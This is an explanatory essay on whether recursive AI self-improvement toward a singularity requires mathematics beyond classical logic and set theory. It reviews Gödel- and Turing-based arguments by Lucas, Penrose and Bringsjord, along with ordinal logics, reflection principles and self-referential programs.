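# Does an AI singularity require new mathematics beyond classical logic and set theory?

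## The claim and the mathematics it refers to

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machines improve machines at an accelerating rate, until people can no longer follow or control what happens. It would come about through recursive self-improvement, in which a system produces a better version of itself, that version produces a better one, and so on. Most doubts concern hardware, money, data or the growing difficulty of research. A smaller group of critics argues on grounds of logic that a machine confined to classical two-valued logic, or one that set theory can fully describe, can never improve itself without end, and that a singularity would therefore need new mathematics.

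The idea of such a runaway process goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Alan Turing. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) expected an "explosion" once people could set a machine to designing a better machine. His better-known *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. The word "singularity" spread later, mainly through the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted a change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth, caused by the creation of entities with greater-than-human intelligence. In mathematics, a singularity is a point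 where a function breaks down, as 1/x does at zero. In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) warn against reading the word that strictly here, where it loosely means a point at which our models break.

Some people who run AI companies now say the singularity has begun. Sam Altman of OpenAI claimed in July 2026 that it had arrived (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026). *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), an Anthropic co-founder's account of his speech to a meeting of the International Monetary Fund, places the world in its early stages. Such statements have some empirical basis. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in one year as they would have in two at the earlier rate, and that AI help in writing code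 accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. METR attached substantial uncertainty to this estimate, and Anthropic had commissioned the report. Such rapid improvement is compatible with a ceiling, so the estimate doesn't answer the objection from logic, which is about whether a ceiling exists.

### The argument in four steps

Reconstructed from its various versions, the argument is this:

1. An AI is a formal system: a language with axioms and rules of proof that a computer can check.
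2. The axioms and rules of a formal system fix in advance everything it can reach.
3. Open-ended self-improvement, which keeps producing real improvements and never settles at a ceiling, has to leave that fixed territory.
4. So a singularity needs new mathematics.

Defenders of the claim emphasize different steps in the argument. In the fullest current defence, *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026) argue that a system with fixed axioms or purposes eventually exhausts them. Their remedy is to use several logical domains side by side, an idea they take from the philosopher Gotthard Günther's work of the 1970s. In *Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition*, Kauffman and Roli (2024) maintain that nobody can deduce the novelties of biological evolution with mathematics based on set theory, which is relevant to machines if they must find novelties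 of the same kind. The philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961) and the physicist Roger Penrose (1994) argued from Gödel's theorems that no machine can match the human mathematical mind. The Princeton mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) makes a milder, related claim in *AI will not make mathematicians obsolete*, that people still have to build the haystacks in which AI finds needles.

The argument has two gaps even if its premises are true. First, steps 1 to 3 support only the conclusion that no AI can improve itself without end. Step 4 needs the further premise that some other mathematics would remove this limit. That premise is awkward, because if a computer can check proofs in the new mathematics, then that mathematics is also a formal system and step 2 applies to it too. Second, a singularity need not be open-ended. Good asked only that machines leave human intelligence far behind. A process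 that accelerated for a decade and then levelled off far above any human would count as a singularity by the usual definition, and step 3 does not rule it out.

### From syllogisms to set theory

Critics of machine reasoning often call its logic "Aristotelian". Aristotle's own system, the syllogistic, is a set of patterns for drawing a conclusion from two premises. Kakas (2025), in *Aristotle's Original Idea For and Against Logic in the era of AI*, gives the pattern "All As are Bs; all Bs are Cs; so all As are Cs" and illustrates it with cats. All cats are four-legged and all four-legged things are runners, so all cats are runners. The argument is still valid if "cats" is replaced with "bananas", although the premises are then absurd, because validity depends only on the form of the sentences.

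The syllogistic is too weak for mathematics. It has no good way to handle relations between things, such as "larger than". George Boole turned logic into a kind of algebra in 1854, a step that Asvin G. (2025), in *The Second Machine Turn*, places at the start of a line leading through Hilbert, Gödel and Turing to today's proof-checking software. Gottlob Frege then supplied the missing expressive power later in the nineteenth century, with symbols for "for every" and "there is" that can nest inside each other. In this notation

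$$\forall x\,\exists y\,(y > x)$$

means that every number has some larger number, which is true of the whole numbers. If the two symbols at the front change places, the formula means that some single number is larger than all of them, which is false.

Classical logic is Frege's system as refined by his successors. Two of its features matter in this debate: every statement is either true or false, and a contradiction implies every statement. The second takes two steps to derive. Suppose it is raining and also not raining. Since it is raining, "it is raining or the moon is larger than the sun" is true. Since it is also not raining, the moon must be larger than the sun. Any other statement could replace the one about the moon.

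Logic alone does not supply any objects to reason about. Mathematics uses sets for this, and the early, naive idea was that any property defines a set. Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in this idea by considering the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. If this set belongs to itself, then it does not, and if it does not, then it does. Kurzweil recounts in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence, Part 1* that this alarmed Russell because a contradiction in the notion of a set put the basis of all mathematics in doubt. Under classical logic, a single contradiction makes every statement provable.

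The standard repair is ZFC, a list of axioms named for Ernst Zermelo, Abraham Fraenkel and the axiom of choice. ZFC lets mathematicians use a property only to select members of an existing set, so Russell's set never arises. Another of its axioms, extensionality, makes two sets identical when they have the same members, so {2, 3} and "the primes below 5" are one set under two descriptions. Kauffman and Roli base their objection on this axiom. ZFC also treats numbers as sets. Zero is the empty set, one is the set containing zero, two is the set containing zero and one, and mathematicians can build almost all present mathematics from there.

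### Formal systems, programs and their limits

A formal system much smaller than ZFC shows what step 2 means. Its only axiom is "0 is even", and its only rule is that "n + 2 is even" follows from "n is even". The system yields "4 is even" after two steps and "1,000,000 is even" after half a million, but it never yields "3 is even". The axiom and the rule determine all of these results before anyone derives them.

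Step 2 is right about formal systems, but an answer that is "fixed in advance" can still take a long time to find. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's model Claude, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, describes the formal proof as an archive of 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The axioms had already fixed the answer, but reaching it took more than a century and a half. A machine could therefore improve enormously just by getting faster at working out what existing axioms imply.

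A program is a finite list of instructions, and a question is computable when some program always halts with the right answer. Whether a given number is prime is computable. For example, a program can test 91 by dividing it by 2, 3, 4 and so on until it finds that 7 divides it evenly. A program can also list every theorem of a formal system by going through all possible strings of symbols, checking whether each is a correct proof, and outputting the last line of those that are. Conversely, a program's starting state can serve as an axiom and its instructions as rules, which makes every run of the program a derivation. This correspondence between programs and formal systems makes step 1 plausible.

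In 1936 Turing proved that some questions are not computable. His example, now known as the halting problem, is to determine for any program and input whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a program H could always do this. Then a programmer could write another program, D, that takes the text of a program and uses H to find out whether that program halts when run on its own text. D then does the opposite, looping forever if H outputs "halts" and stopping if H outputs "runs forever". When D is run on its own text, whatever H outputs about D is wrong, so H cannot exist. H would have settled Goldbach's conjecture of 1742 without any number theory, because a program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes will halt only if the conjecture is false. Turing's proof rules out a single method that works for all programs, but many individual cases are easy,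 such as a loop with no exit.

Kurt Gödel had published the corresponding results about proof in 1931. His first incompleteness theorem concerns any formal system F that is consistent (free of contradictions) and contains ordinary arithmetic, with both addition and multiplication. In every such system there is a statement that F can neither prove nor refute. Gödel assigned numbers to formulas and proofs, so that facts about proofs became facts about numbers, and then constructed an arithmetical sentence G equivalent to "F contains no proof of G". If F did contain a proof of G, then F could also confirm by calculation that this proof exists, which amounts to refuting G, and F would be inconsistent. So a consistent F has no proof of G, which means that G is true. (To show that F cannot refute G either, Gödel needed a slightly stronger assumption than consistency. J. Barkley Rosser got rid of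 it in 1936 by changing the sentence.)

By the second incompleteness theorem, such a system cannot prove its own consistency. Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, cannot prove itself consistent, but ZFC can prove that it is. Proving that ZFC is consistent requires still stronger assumptions.

Both theorems have conditions, which writers who cite them against AI sometimes forget. Arithmetic with addition but no multiplication is complete, meaning its axioms prove or disprove every statement in its language. The syllogistic is too weak to express arithmetic, so Gödel's theorems would not apply to a machine that reasoned only as Aristotle prescribed.

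### Three meanings of "requires"

Suppose that step 4 were correct. It would still leave open who needs the new mathematics.

The claim could be about the machine, meaning that an AI has to reason in a new logic or from new axioms to keep improving. Hegelich and colleagues hold this view, since they want several logical domains inside the system itself.

The claim could instead mean that the people who build the AI need new mathematics. Good made a similar claim about science in general in 1965, when he wrote that designing an ultraintelligent machine would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought or both. As a general principle, the idea that builders need new theory first has a poor record. Thomas Newcomen had a working steam engine in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot founded the theory of heat engines, and evolution produced the human brain without any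 theory. Klainerman points out that AI so far has not needed new mathematics either, since neural networks consist of linear algebra, calculus and probability.

Observers could instead be the ones who need new mathematics, to predict the machine or guarantee how it will behave. The need for new theory is easiest to believe here. Everitt and colleagues note that a human-level AI could be hard to predict even with its blueprint. Kauffman and Roli's claim is also about observers, because it concerns what someone can deduce in advance. The biosphere produced its novelties without anyone deducing them. If the same holds for machines, nobody can forecast where self-improvement leads, but the machines can still get there. Observers' need for new mathematics is therefore a reason to worry about control, but not a reason to expect that a singularity has to wait.

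### Neural networks and step 1

Step 1 fits the AI of the 1970s fairly well, when programmers wrote down facts and rules and a program drew the consequences. It fits a neural network badly. The basic unit of a network multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds the results and applies a simple function, for example

$$y = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b).$$

The output is 1.5 when the weights are 2 and −1, b = 0.5 and both inputs are 1. A language model has billions of weights. It turns a text into lists of numbers, passes them through many layers of such units, and produces a probability for each possible next piece of text, from which the program usually draws at random. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. None of this is deduction from axioms. A weight of 2 is not a statement, so it cannot be true or false. Given the two premises about cats,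 a good model will almost certainly produce the conclusion that all cats are runners, but no rule of inference guarantees this. It may also output a sentence in one conversation and its negation in the next, but it does not then output every sentence, even though in classical logic a contradiction implies every sentence.

Critics of current AI accept this description. Kakas writes that language models have no underlying formal reasoning system, and considers this a defect. Hegelich and colleagues describe a language model as a function from inputs to probabilities, and say the Gödelian problem arises in the older, rule-based programs.

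However, the program that runs the network is an ordinary computation. A formal system can describe every multiplication in it, and the halting problem applies to it as it does to any other program. Step 1 can be read in two ways. It could mean that a formal system can describe the AI's computation, which is true, but equally true of a weather simulation. It could also mean that the AI's conclusions are the theorems of some formal system, which is false of neural networks. The appeal to Gödel needs the second reading, because his theorems limit what a system can prove, not what a program can output. A one-line program can print "ZFC is consistent", which ZFC cannot prove if it is true, but the program has no proof of the sentence and could print a false one just as easily.

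Under the weaker reading, step 2 also needs rewording, because the program determines the output only in combination with any random draws and its inputs, which come from outside. Defenders can still try to show that a fixed program faces a ceiling whatever its inputs, and Hegelich and colleagues attempt a proof for every fixed architecture, whether or not it reasons from axioms. That version is harder to dismiss than one that equates AI with deduction.

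The stronger reading does hold for one kind of work, in which a network writes proofs and accepts only those that pass a checker such as Lean. The accepted results are theorems of a formal system, so Gödel's theorems apply to them in full.

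## Incompleteness, and what a reasoner gains by adding axioms

Gödel's first theorem implies that there are truths of arithmetic that a network writing proofs for Lean can never prove. Some philosophers think this limit applies to all machines but not to people. Even if they are wrong about people, the limit might still stop a self-improving machine, unless the machine can overcome it by changing its axioms.

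### The argument that minds outrun machines

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, starts from the premise that a machine is by its nature a concrete instance of a formal system. It has finitely many parts, so it has a definite number of types of operation and starting assumptions, which someone with enough paper could write down as rules and axioms. The statements the machine can produce as true are the theorems of that system. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence that it cannot produce. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true, so the machine is not a complete model of that person's mind.

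Adding the missing sentence as an axiom produces a second machine with a Gödel sentence of its own, and adding that sentence produces a third machine with the same problem. Lucas compares the dispute to a game in which the mechanist first names a definite machine and the opponent then looks for something it can't do. The mechanist could also automate the additions with a "Gödelizing operator", which repeatedly adds the Gödel sentence of the current system. Lucas is right that Gödel's construction still works on the enlarged system, because the infinite list of axioms comes from a finite rule.

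Turing (1950) had already objected, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, that such a victory is over only one machine, and that nobody could triumph over all machines at once. For Lucas this is beside the point, because the mechanist has to name a single machine that can do everything a mind can. He grants that machines surpass people in some respects and that the question they fail on is rather trivial, and he isn't arguing that minds are superior.

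This makes Lucas's argument much less of a threat to the singularity than it seems. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* points out that if the argument succeeds, nobody can build a machine with all the cognitive abilities of a human. But an AI could lack one trivial ability and still be far better than people at designing AIs. Lucas even allows that engineers might one day create a mind out of valves and relays, though he would refuse to call it a machine because it got the Gödel question right. So his thesis is compatible with an artefact that improves itself forever.

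In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, a retrospect on his earlier paper, Lucas (2003) explained that he used Gödel's theorem because it raises the question of truth, even though Turing's halting theorem is easier to prove and applies to machines directly. His argument assumes that the person knows the missing sentence is true, and this assumption needs more support than any other part of the argument.

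A recent restatement makes the dependence explicit. It concerns Π₁ sentences, which state that every whole number passes some test that a program can carry out. Goldbach's conjecture is one, because a program can check any given even number. "F is consistent" is another, because a program can check whether any given proof in F ends in a contradiction. Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) argues roughly as follows:

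1. Suppose that a machine M produces exactly the Π₁ sentences that an ideal human mathematician H can prove.
2. By Gödel's theorem, there is a true Π₁ sentence G that M never produces.
3. If H can recognise that M never produces a false Π₁ sentence, then H can infer that G is true.
4. H can then prove something that M cannot, which contradicts the first step.

Since M could have been any machine, no machine matches H. The argument is valid if H can do what the third step requires.

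### Who knows that the system is consistent?

Gödel proved only that G is true if the system is consistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960 that the system can prove this conditional too, so up to this point the person and the machine have proved the same thing. To conclude that G is true, the person has to know that the system is consistent. The machine can't prove that, and in the cases that matter the person can't either.

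This is easy to overlook with Peano arithmetic, since almost every mathematician is certain that it is consistent. But a system that captures everything a human mathematician could ever prove might have billions of rules with no visible meaning, and nobody could tell by inspection whether it was consistent. Experts have been wrong about much smaller systems. Russell's paradox showed in 1902 that Frege's axioms were inconsistent. Alonzo Church published a new foundation for logic in 1932, and his students Stephen Kleene and J. Barkley Rosser derived a contradiction from it in 1935. In 1942, Rosser did the same for a system that W. V. Quine had published in 1940.

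Lucas replies that the second incompleteness theorem rules out only a formal proof of consistency inside the system, and that people can argue for its consistency informally from outside it. He adds that people can decide to be consistent, by resolving to withdraw one side of any contradiction they find. However, a programmer can give a machine the same policy, and neither a person nor a machine can know that it is consistent just by adopting that policy.

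People also have Gödel sentences of a sort. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley proposed this one in 1962: "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, but everyone else can see that it is true and assert it without contradiction. Few people would conclude from this that everyone else has a different kind of mind from Lucas.

Penrose used a version of Lucas's argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), and in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) he tried to close the gap. Suppose a mathematician, Ada, hypothesizes that her mathematical reasoning is equivalent to some system F. She trusts her own reasoning, so on this hypothesis she concludes that F is sound, meaning that it proves only truths. Let F′ be F together with the statement "Ada is F". On the same hypothesis, F′ is also sound, so Ada can conclude that its Gödel sentence is true. But F′ should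 be able to prove everything she can work out on the hypothesis, and it cannot prove its own Gödel sentence. Penrose concluded that Ada is not F, whatever F is, and inferred that the brain must exploit some physical process that no computer can simulate.

The philosopher David Chalmers rejects Gödelian arguments in general in *The Singularity*, his reply to critics of his earlier essay. In his 1995 analysis of Penrose's book, he argues that, given some natural-looking rules for belief, any reasoner who is certain of being sound falls into contradiction, whether or not it is a machine. The contradiction arises through the kind of self-reference that Gödel used (Löb's theorem, about a system's trust in its own proofs, is closely related). Penrose's contradiction is therefore real, but the premise to give up is that Ada knows she is sound.

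### Machines that make mistakes

Turing gave a more general answer in a 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society. He said that a machine expected to be infallible cannot also be intelligent, and that the theorems put no limit on the intelligence of a machine that makes no claim to infallibility. Mathematicians publish conjectures, make errors and retract them, so their collected output is not the set of theorems of a sound system.

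Lucas discusses two ways of developing this answer. Putnam suggested to him that people are machines, but inconsistent ones. Lucas objects that an inconsistent system proves everything, whereas people reject contradictions once they notice them. In his view, human errors are like the occasional malfunctions of a machine with sound rules. The logician Hartley Rogers suggested a machine that adopts unproved statements, such as Goldbach's conjecture, as provisional axioms and drops them if they lead to a contradiction. Lucas points out that this machine might adopt the negation of its Gödel sentence, which is false but would never lead to a contradiction, so the machine would never find its mistake. He also argues that if the machine adopts and drops axioms by definite rules, Gödel's method applies to those rules as well.

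This last step doesn't hold in general. Consider a machine that treats every Π₁ sentence as true until it finds a counterexample. It revises its verdict on each sentence at most once, and every verdict is eventually correct, including those on the Gödel sentences of all consistent systems. Gödel's method needs a program that lists the machine's final conclusions, but no such program exists, because nobody can tell at any point which of its current conclusions are final. The machine would be a poor mathematician, since it asserts many falsehoods along the way, but it shows that Turing was right about what a machine gains when it is allowed to err.

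Penrose did not think that errors mattered much, because mathematicians correct them, and he assumed that what they would accept after enough checking is true. He extended the argument to machines that learn. If people can write down the training procedure, then the procedure and everything it produces form one computation, and a trained robot that knew the procedure could apply Gödel's argument to itself. But the robot would also have to know that its training had led it only to truths, and no one knows this about any training procedure, including a human education.

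In the 2024 paper *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, the mathematician Alexander Bastounis and colleagues prove a modern version of the trade-off between ability and infallibility. They say an AI reasons consistently if it can handle a problem in every equivalent wording, which is different from what logicians mean by "consistent". For some problems, including some in basic arithmetic, they prove that any AI that reasons consistently and always answers will give plausible wrong answers infinitely often. The paradox is that some other AI, which doesn't have to handle every wording, gets the same problems right.

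A simplified example (not theirs) shows why wording can matter so much. Suppose the question is whether a number is zero, and the questioner may describe the number with a program that prints its decimal digits. One such program only prints zeros. Another prints zeros while it runs some unrelated program in the background, and prints a 1 if that program ever stops. An AI that classified all such descriptions correctly would have solved the halting problem. If the questioner has to write zero as "0", the AI only needs to check whether the number is written that way.

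Bastounis and colleagues also prove that detecting the wrong answers is strictly harder than solving the original problems, even for methods that only have to succeed with some probability. An AI that accepts every wording and never errs must therefore sometimes answer "I don't know". This limits any single AI but does little to prevent improvement. An AI that always answers "I don't know" also never errs, and a better one answers more questions. A programmer can always add a few more correct answers by hand, so no trustworthy AI of this kind is the best possible.

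### Bringsjord's argument against the singularity

Selmer Bringsjord, who directs an AI and reasoning laboratory at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, aimed an argument of this family at the singularity itself. His 2012 paper *Belief in the Singularity is Logically Brittle* was one of the responses that Chalmers answered. It sorts machines by what they could compute with unlimited time and memory. Ordinary computers are in class M2, along with Turing machines. Class M3 contains hypothetical devices that compute more, for instance by solving the halting problem. The main argument then goes like this:

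1. AI is in M2.
2. A machine in M2 can never create a machine in M3.
3. Intelligence far beyond the human level would require M3.
4. So AI can never get there by building its own successors.

Bringsjord repeats the second premise in Mind Matters' *What AI Machines Won't Be Able to Achieve* (2022), where he calls the singularity a mathematical impossibility and cites Gödel in support. Gödel's public conclusion was more cautious. He argued in a 1951 lecture that either the human mind infinitely surpasses every finite machine, or there are problems about whole-number equations that no mind can solve. Neither alternative implies that machines cannot build better machines.

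The second premise is correct if "create" means "write the program of". A machine in M2 that writes a program can also run it, so the original could have computed whatever its successor computes, given enough time. The same holds for a chain of a million successors. Chalmers objects that a machine that can manipulate the physical world might assemble an M3 device, if such a device is physically possible. But it is doubtful that any physical process can compute anything a Turing machine cannot, and the argument has a worse problem.

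That problem is the third premise. Chalmers observes that M2 can include mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein, and that Bringsjord gives no reason to think any human is near the top of it. In the Mind Matters interview, Bringsjord answers that only speed can improve within a class, and that speed isn't intelligence, since nobody cares how quickly Aristotle worked. But programs in the same class also differ in method. To find the greatest common divisor of two 100-digit numbers, one program might try every candidate, which would take vastly longer than the age of the universe on any computer. Another might use Euclid's algorithm, which needs at most 500 divisions. Both compute the same function, but the second is faster because it uses a better idea.

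Bringsjord also argues that humans are in M3, so AI, being in M2, can't catch up with them. In the interview, he supports this by noting that mathematicians reason about infinite sets, which are too big to put into an algorithm. But they do this with finite proofs, which software routinely checks. He also challenged believers in AI to produce a machine that contributes to mathematics, and said that no machine could turn a given sentence into a coherent 500-word story, but machines now do both. Chalmers adds that if some natural process did put the brain in M3, engineers could presumably use the same process in an AI.

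Mind Matters (2025) reports an even stronger claim by Winston Ewert, who argues from the halting problem that an algorithm can only create algorithms less sophisticated than itself. Taken literally, this is false. A program a few lines long can write out every possible program, shortest first. It will eventually write out some that are far more sophisticated than itself, though it can't identify them.

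### Climbing out of Peano arithmetic

None of these arguments shows that people escape Gödel's theorems. The theorems would still seriously limit a machine that could not add to its starting axioms, but both machines and people can add axioms. Logicians have studied in detail what happens when a reasoner does this step by step.

Start with Peano arithmetic, PA, and write Con(T) for the arithmetical sentence expressing that no proof in the system T ends in a contradiction. Then build

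$$T_0 = \mathrm{PA}, \qquad T_{n+1} = T_n + \mathrm{Con}(T_n).$$

Each system in the sequence proves that the previous one is consistent, which the previous one could not prove itself. Each is also as trustworthy as the one before it, in the sense that if all the axioms of Tₙ are true of the whole numbers, then so is the new axiom, Con(Tₙ). This is because a system with true axioms proves only truths, and so never proves a contradiction. Someone who accepts PA as true therefore has a good reason to accept T₁, although PA does not prove the new axiom.

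The sequence can continue after all the finite steps. A program can list the axioms of T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on together, which gives a combined system, T_ω. This system can't prove its own consistency statement, and adding that statement with the Gödelizing operator gives T_{ω+1}. The subscripts are ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. The first infinite ordinal is ω, followed by ω+1, ω+2 and so on up to ω·2, and much later by ω² and ω^ω. At an ordinal with an immediate predecessor, the new system adds the previous system's consistency statement. At an infinite ordinal without one, such as ω or ω·2, it combines the axioms of all the earlier systems. Turing introduced these sequences in his doctoral thesis, published in 1939 as *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*.

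A reasoner gains fairly little by adding consistency statements. Reflection principles, which state that whatever a given system proves is true, are stronger and have consequences that look like normal mathematics. One example is a theorem that Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944. Write a number as a sum of powers of 2, and write the exponents in the same way. Replace every 2 by a 3 and subtract 1. Then replace every 3 by a 4 and subtract 1, and so on. If the starting number is 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. If it is 4, the sequence begins 4, 26, 41, 60 and keeps growing for a very long time, but it too reaches zero, after more than 10^121,000,000 steps. Goodstein's theorem is that the sequence reaches zero from every starting number.

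Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA cannot prove Goodstein's theorem. PA can prove the theorem for any particular starting number, since in principle a long enough calculation will do. PA can even prove the general fact that each of these cases has a proof in PA. The missing step is from "every case is provable" to "every case is true". The uniform reflection principle for a system T supplies it, for every property φ that the language can express:

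$$\forall n\,\big(\mathrm{Prov}_T(\varphi(n)) \rightarrow \varphi(n)\big)$$

Here Prov_T(φ(n)) means that T proves that n has the property φ. PA with this principle for PA added proves Goodstein's theorem.

New axioms also shorten proofs of things that the old axioms could already prove. Gödel announced a result of this kind in 1936. Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski proved in 1971 that no computable function bounds the saving when the old system leaves the new axiom undecided, as PA leaves Con(PA). For any computable function f, some theorem of the old system has a proof of some length k in the new system but no proof of length f(k) or less in the old one. The theorems used to show this are artificial, so it's unclear how often a working mathematician, or an AI, would see savings on this scale. But a new axiom can let a reasoner with limited time prove a theorem whose proofs from the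 old axioms are too long to find.

### An answer hidden in the notation

Adding axioms in this way appears to let a reasoner prove a remarkable amount. Turing showed that for every true Π₁ sentence, some version of T_{ω+1} proves it. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, for example, it has a proof at stage ω+1, which is very early in the sequence.

The result depends on the words "a version of". A computer can't store an infinite ordinal, so it works with a notation, which for ω is a program that lists the finite stages. Many different programs do this. The axiom that T_ω is consistent refers to T_ω through one of these programs, and what the reasoner can prove from the axiom depends on which one.

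Suppose Goldbach's conjecture is true, and suppose a program lists axioms to add to PA. At step n, the program checks whether the n-th even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If it is, the program lists Con(Tₙ). If it isn't, the program lists "0 = 1". Because the conjecture is true, the program never lists "0 = 1", and it lists exactly the axioms that turn PA into T_ω. Suppose we then add the axiom that the system listed by this program is consistent. PA can prove that any counterexample would put "0 = 1" on the list and make the system inconsistent, so with the new axiom we can prove Goldbach's conjecture in a few lines.

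Turing's rules do not let a program insert "0 = 1" directly. Instead, if his program finds a counterexample, it lists stage ω+1 as if it were one of the stages before ω. The system at stage ω would then contain an axiom asserting its own consistency, so by the second incompleteness theorem it would be inconsistent, just as if "0 = 1" had been inserted.

Nobody learns anything about Goldbach's conjecture this way, because one must already know that the conjecture is true to know that the program is a notation for ω. With the plain notation, which just counts upwards, stage ω+1 has no such power. Turing saw this and dismissed the theorem as useless for proving things, using Fermat's last theorem as his example.

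Adding consistency statements to PA can prove only what follows from PA and the true Π₁ sentences, because every consistency statement is itself a Π₁ sentence. Even PA together with all true Π₁ sentences leaves other questions about numbers open. In 1962 the logician Solomon Feferman replaced consistency with uniform reflection and proved a far stronger theorem, that every true sentence of arithmetic is provable at some stage. There is even a single path of notations, each continuing the ones before it, along which all of these truths appear. Feferman needed no stage beyond ω^(ω^(ω+1)), a small ordinal by logicians' standards. His proof is much harder than Turing's, but it also depends on notations that have information about the truth built into them.

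No program can pick out Feferman's path. If one could, another program could list all the axioms along it, giving a single formal system that proves every truth of arithmetic and nothing false, which Gödel's first theorem rules out. Following a path further doesn't guarantee completeness either. Feferman and Clifford Spector showed, also in 1962, that some paths run through all the ordinals that have notations and still miss true Π₁ sentences. There is no general test for whether a program is a genuine notation, and this problem is far harder than the halting problem. Choosing at random doesn't help, because a program that tosses coins has probability zero of producing a consistent extension of PA that settles every question.

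*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) uses ordinals to argue against an endless intelligence explosion. It measures a machine's intelligence, roughly, by how large an ordinal the machine can recognise from a notation. Suppose that machine S designs machine T, knows T's full code, and knows that everything T claims to know is true. S can then name an ordinal larger than all those T would recognise, so S is more intelligent than T by this measure. A chain of machines designed this way would give a descending sequence of ordinals, which must end after finitely many steps (going down from ω, for example, the first step already lands on a finite number).

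The conclusion depends on the assumption that each designer completely understands its successor and knows it to be truthful. The same paper notes that if S and T design U together and neither knows all of U's code, U may be more intelligent than both. A more practically important exception is a designer that trains its successor instead of writing it line by line, because no developer knows that a trained model is right about everything it claims to know. The theorem is better evidence that designers can't fully vouch for successors that surpass them than that such successors can't exist.

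### Where new axioms come from

Every system in this sequence uses classical logic, and the new axioms are sentences in the ordinary language of arithmetic. So if a reasoner has to go beyond its starting axioms to keep improving, it can do so within classical mathematics. Mathematicians have been adding axioms for more than a century. Zermelo stated the axiom of choice explicitly in 1904, and although several leading mathematicians objected strongly, it is now part of ZFC. Set theorists have since studied many "large cardinal" axioms, which assert that infinite sets of enormous size exist. One of the weakest, which asserts that an inaccessible cardinal exists, already implies that ZFC is consistent.

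AI systems that write proofs in Lean already work in a system stronger than ZFC, although most of their proofs don't need the extra strength. Mario Carneiro showed in 2019 that Lean's rules are as strong as ZFC with any finite number of inaccessible cardinals added.

A program could also look for new axioms itself. It could propose candidates, derive their consequences, search for contradictions, and keep the candidates that settle open questions and fit well with what it already accepts. Lucas's point about the Gödelizing operator applies to such a program. If it follows a fixed rule, takes in nothing from outside and never retracts an axiom, then all the axioms it will ever adopt belong to one formal system, which is incomplete if it is consistent. The program can escape this limit by learning from the world or by adopting axioms that it may later have to drop, but neither guarantees that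 it will both adopt only true axioms and eventually reach every truth.

Mathematicians have no guarantee either that a new axiom is consistent with the ones they already use. In the late 1960s William Reinhardt proposed a large cardinal axiom that seemed a natural continuation of the ones set theorists already studied. Kenneth Kunen proved in 1971 that it contradicts ZFC.

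## How far a program can go by rewriting itself

Adding axioms changes the premises a program reasons from, but not the program itself. A self-improving machine could change much more, including its search methods, its memory and the code that does the rewriting. It would still be subject to the limits that Turing found, but those limits leave far more room for improvement than critics often assume.

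### One computation from start to finish

A seed program may output a second version of itself, which outputs a third, and so on. An interpreter, a program that runs other programs from their text, can run the whole series by switching to the new text whenever the current version replaces its code. The interpreter never changes, so the entire history is a single run of one fixed program.

It follows that no version can solve a problem that no fixed program can solve, as with Bringsjord's chains of successors. For example, if version 1,000 could solve the halting problem, a fixed program could solve it too, by running the seed until version 1,000 appeared and then passing every question to that version.

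In *A model of RSI*, a post to SL4, an early mailing list for singularity enthusiasts, Denis (2008) called self-rewriting an illusion because nothing sharply separates a program from its data. His example is a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. The program keeps a constantly changing list of pending moves. One could call this list a program that rewrites itself, but the code managing the list stays the same.

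This does not rule out self-improvement. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) reviews many objections to self-improvement, including a short purported proof that it is impossible. Suppose a program cannot solve problem X, rewrites itself, and then solves X. The rewriting was part of solving X, so the original program could solve X after all, which is a contradiction. But the argument uses "can solve" in two senses. The original program can solve X eventually, through its successor, but it may be unable to solve X within a given time.

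### Programs that use their own code

A program that rewrites itself needs access to its own code, which seems to start a regress. If the program contains a full description of itself, that description has to contain a description of the description, and so on. Yampolskiy lists a regress of this kind among the obstacles. The logician Stephen Kleene had found a way around it in 1938, and an English sentence shows the trick:

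> Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction writes out the whole instruction, even though it quotes only half of itself.

Kleene's second recursion theorem makes this general. Let f be any computable operation that turns program texts into program texts, and write φₑ for the function that program e computes. Then some program e satisfies

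$$\varphi_e = \varphi_{f(e)}.$$

In other words, e behaves exactly like the text that f produces from e, so a programmer can include the line "let s be my own source code" in a program and assume it works. The program can then count its own lines, simulate itself for a million steps or output an edited copy. Simulation usually saves no time, so a program generally has no quick way to find out what it will do.

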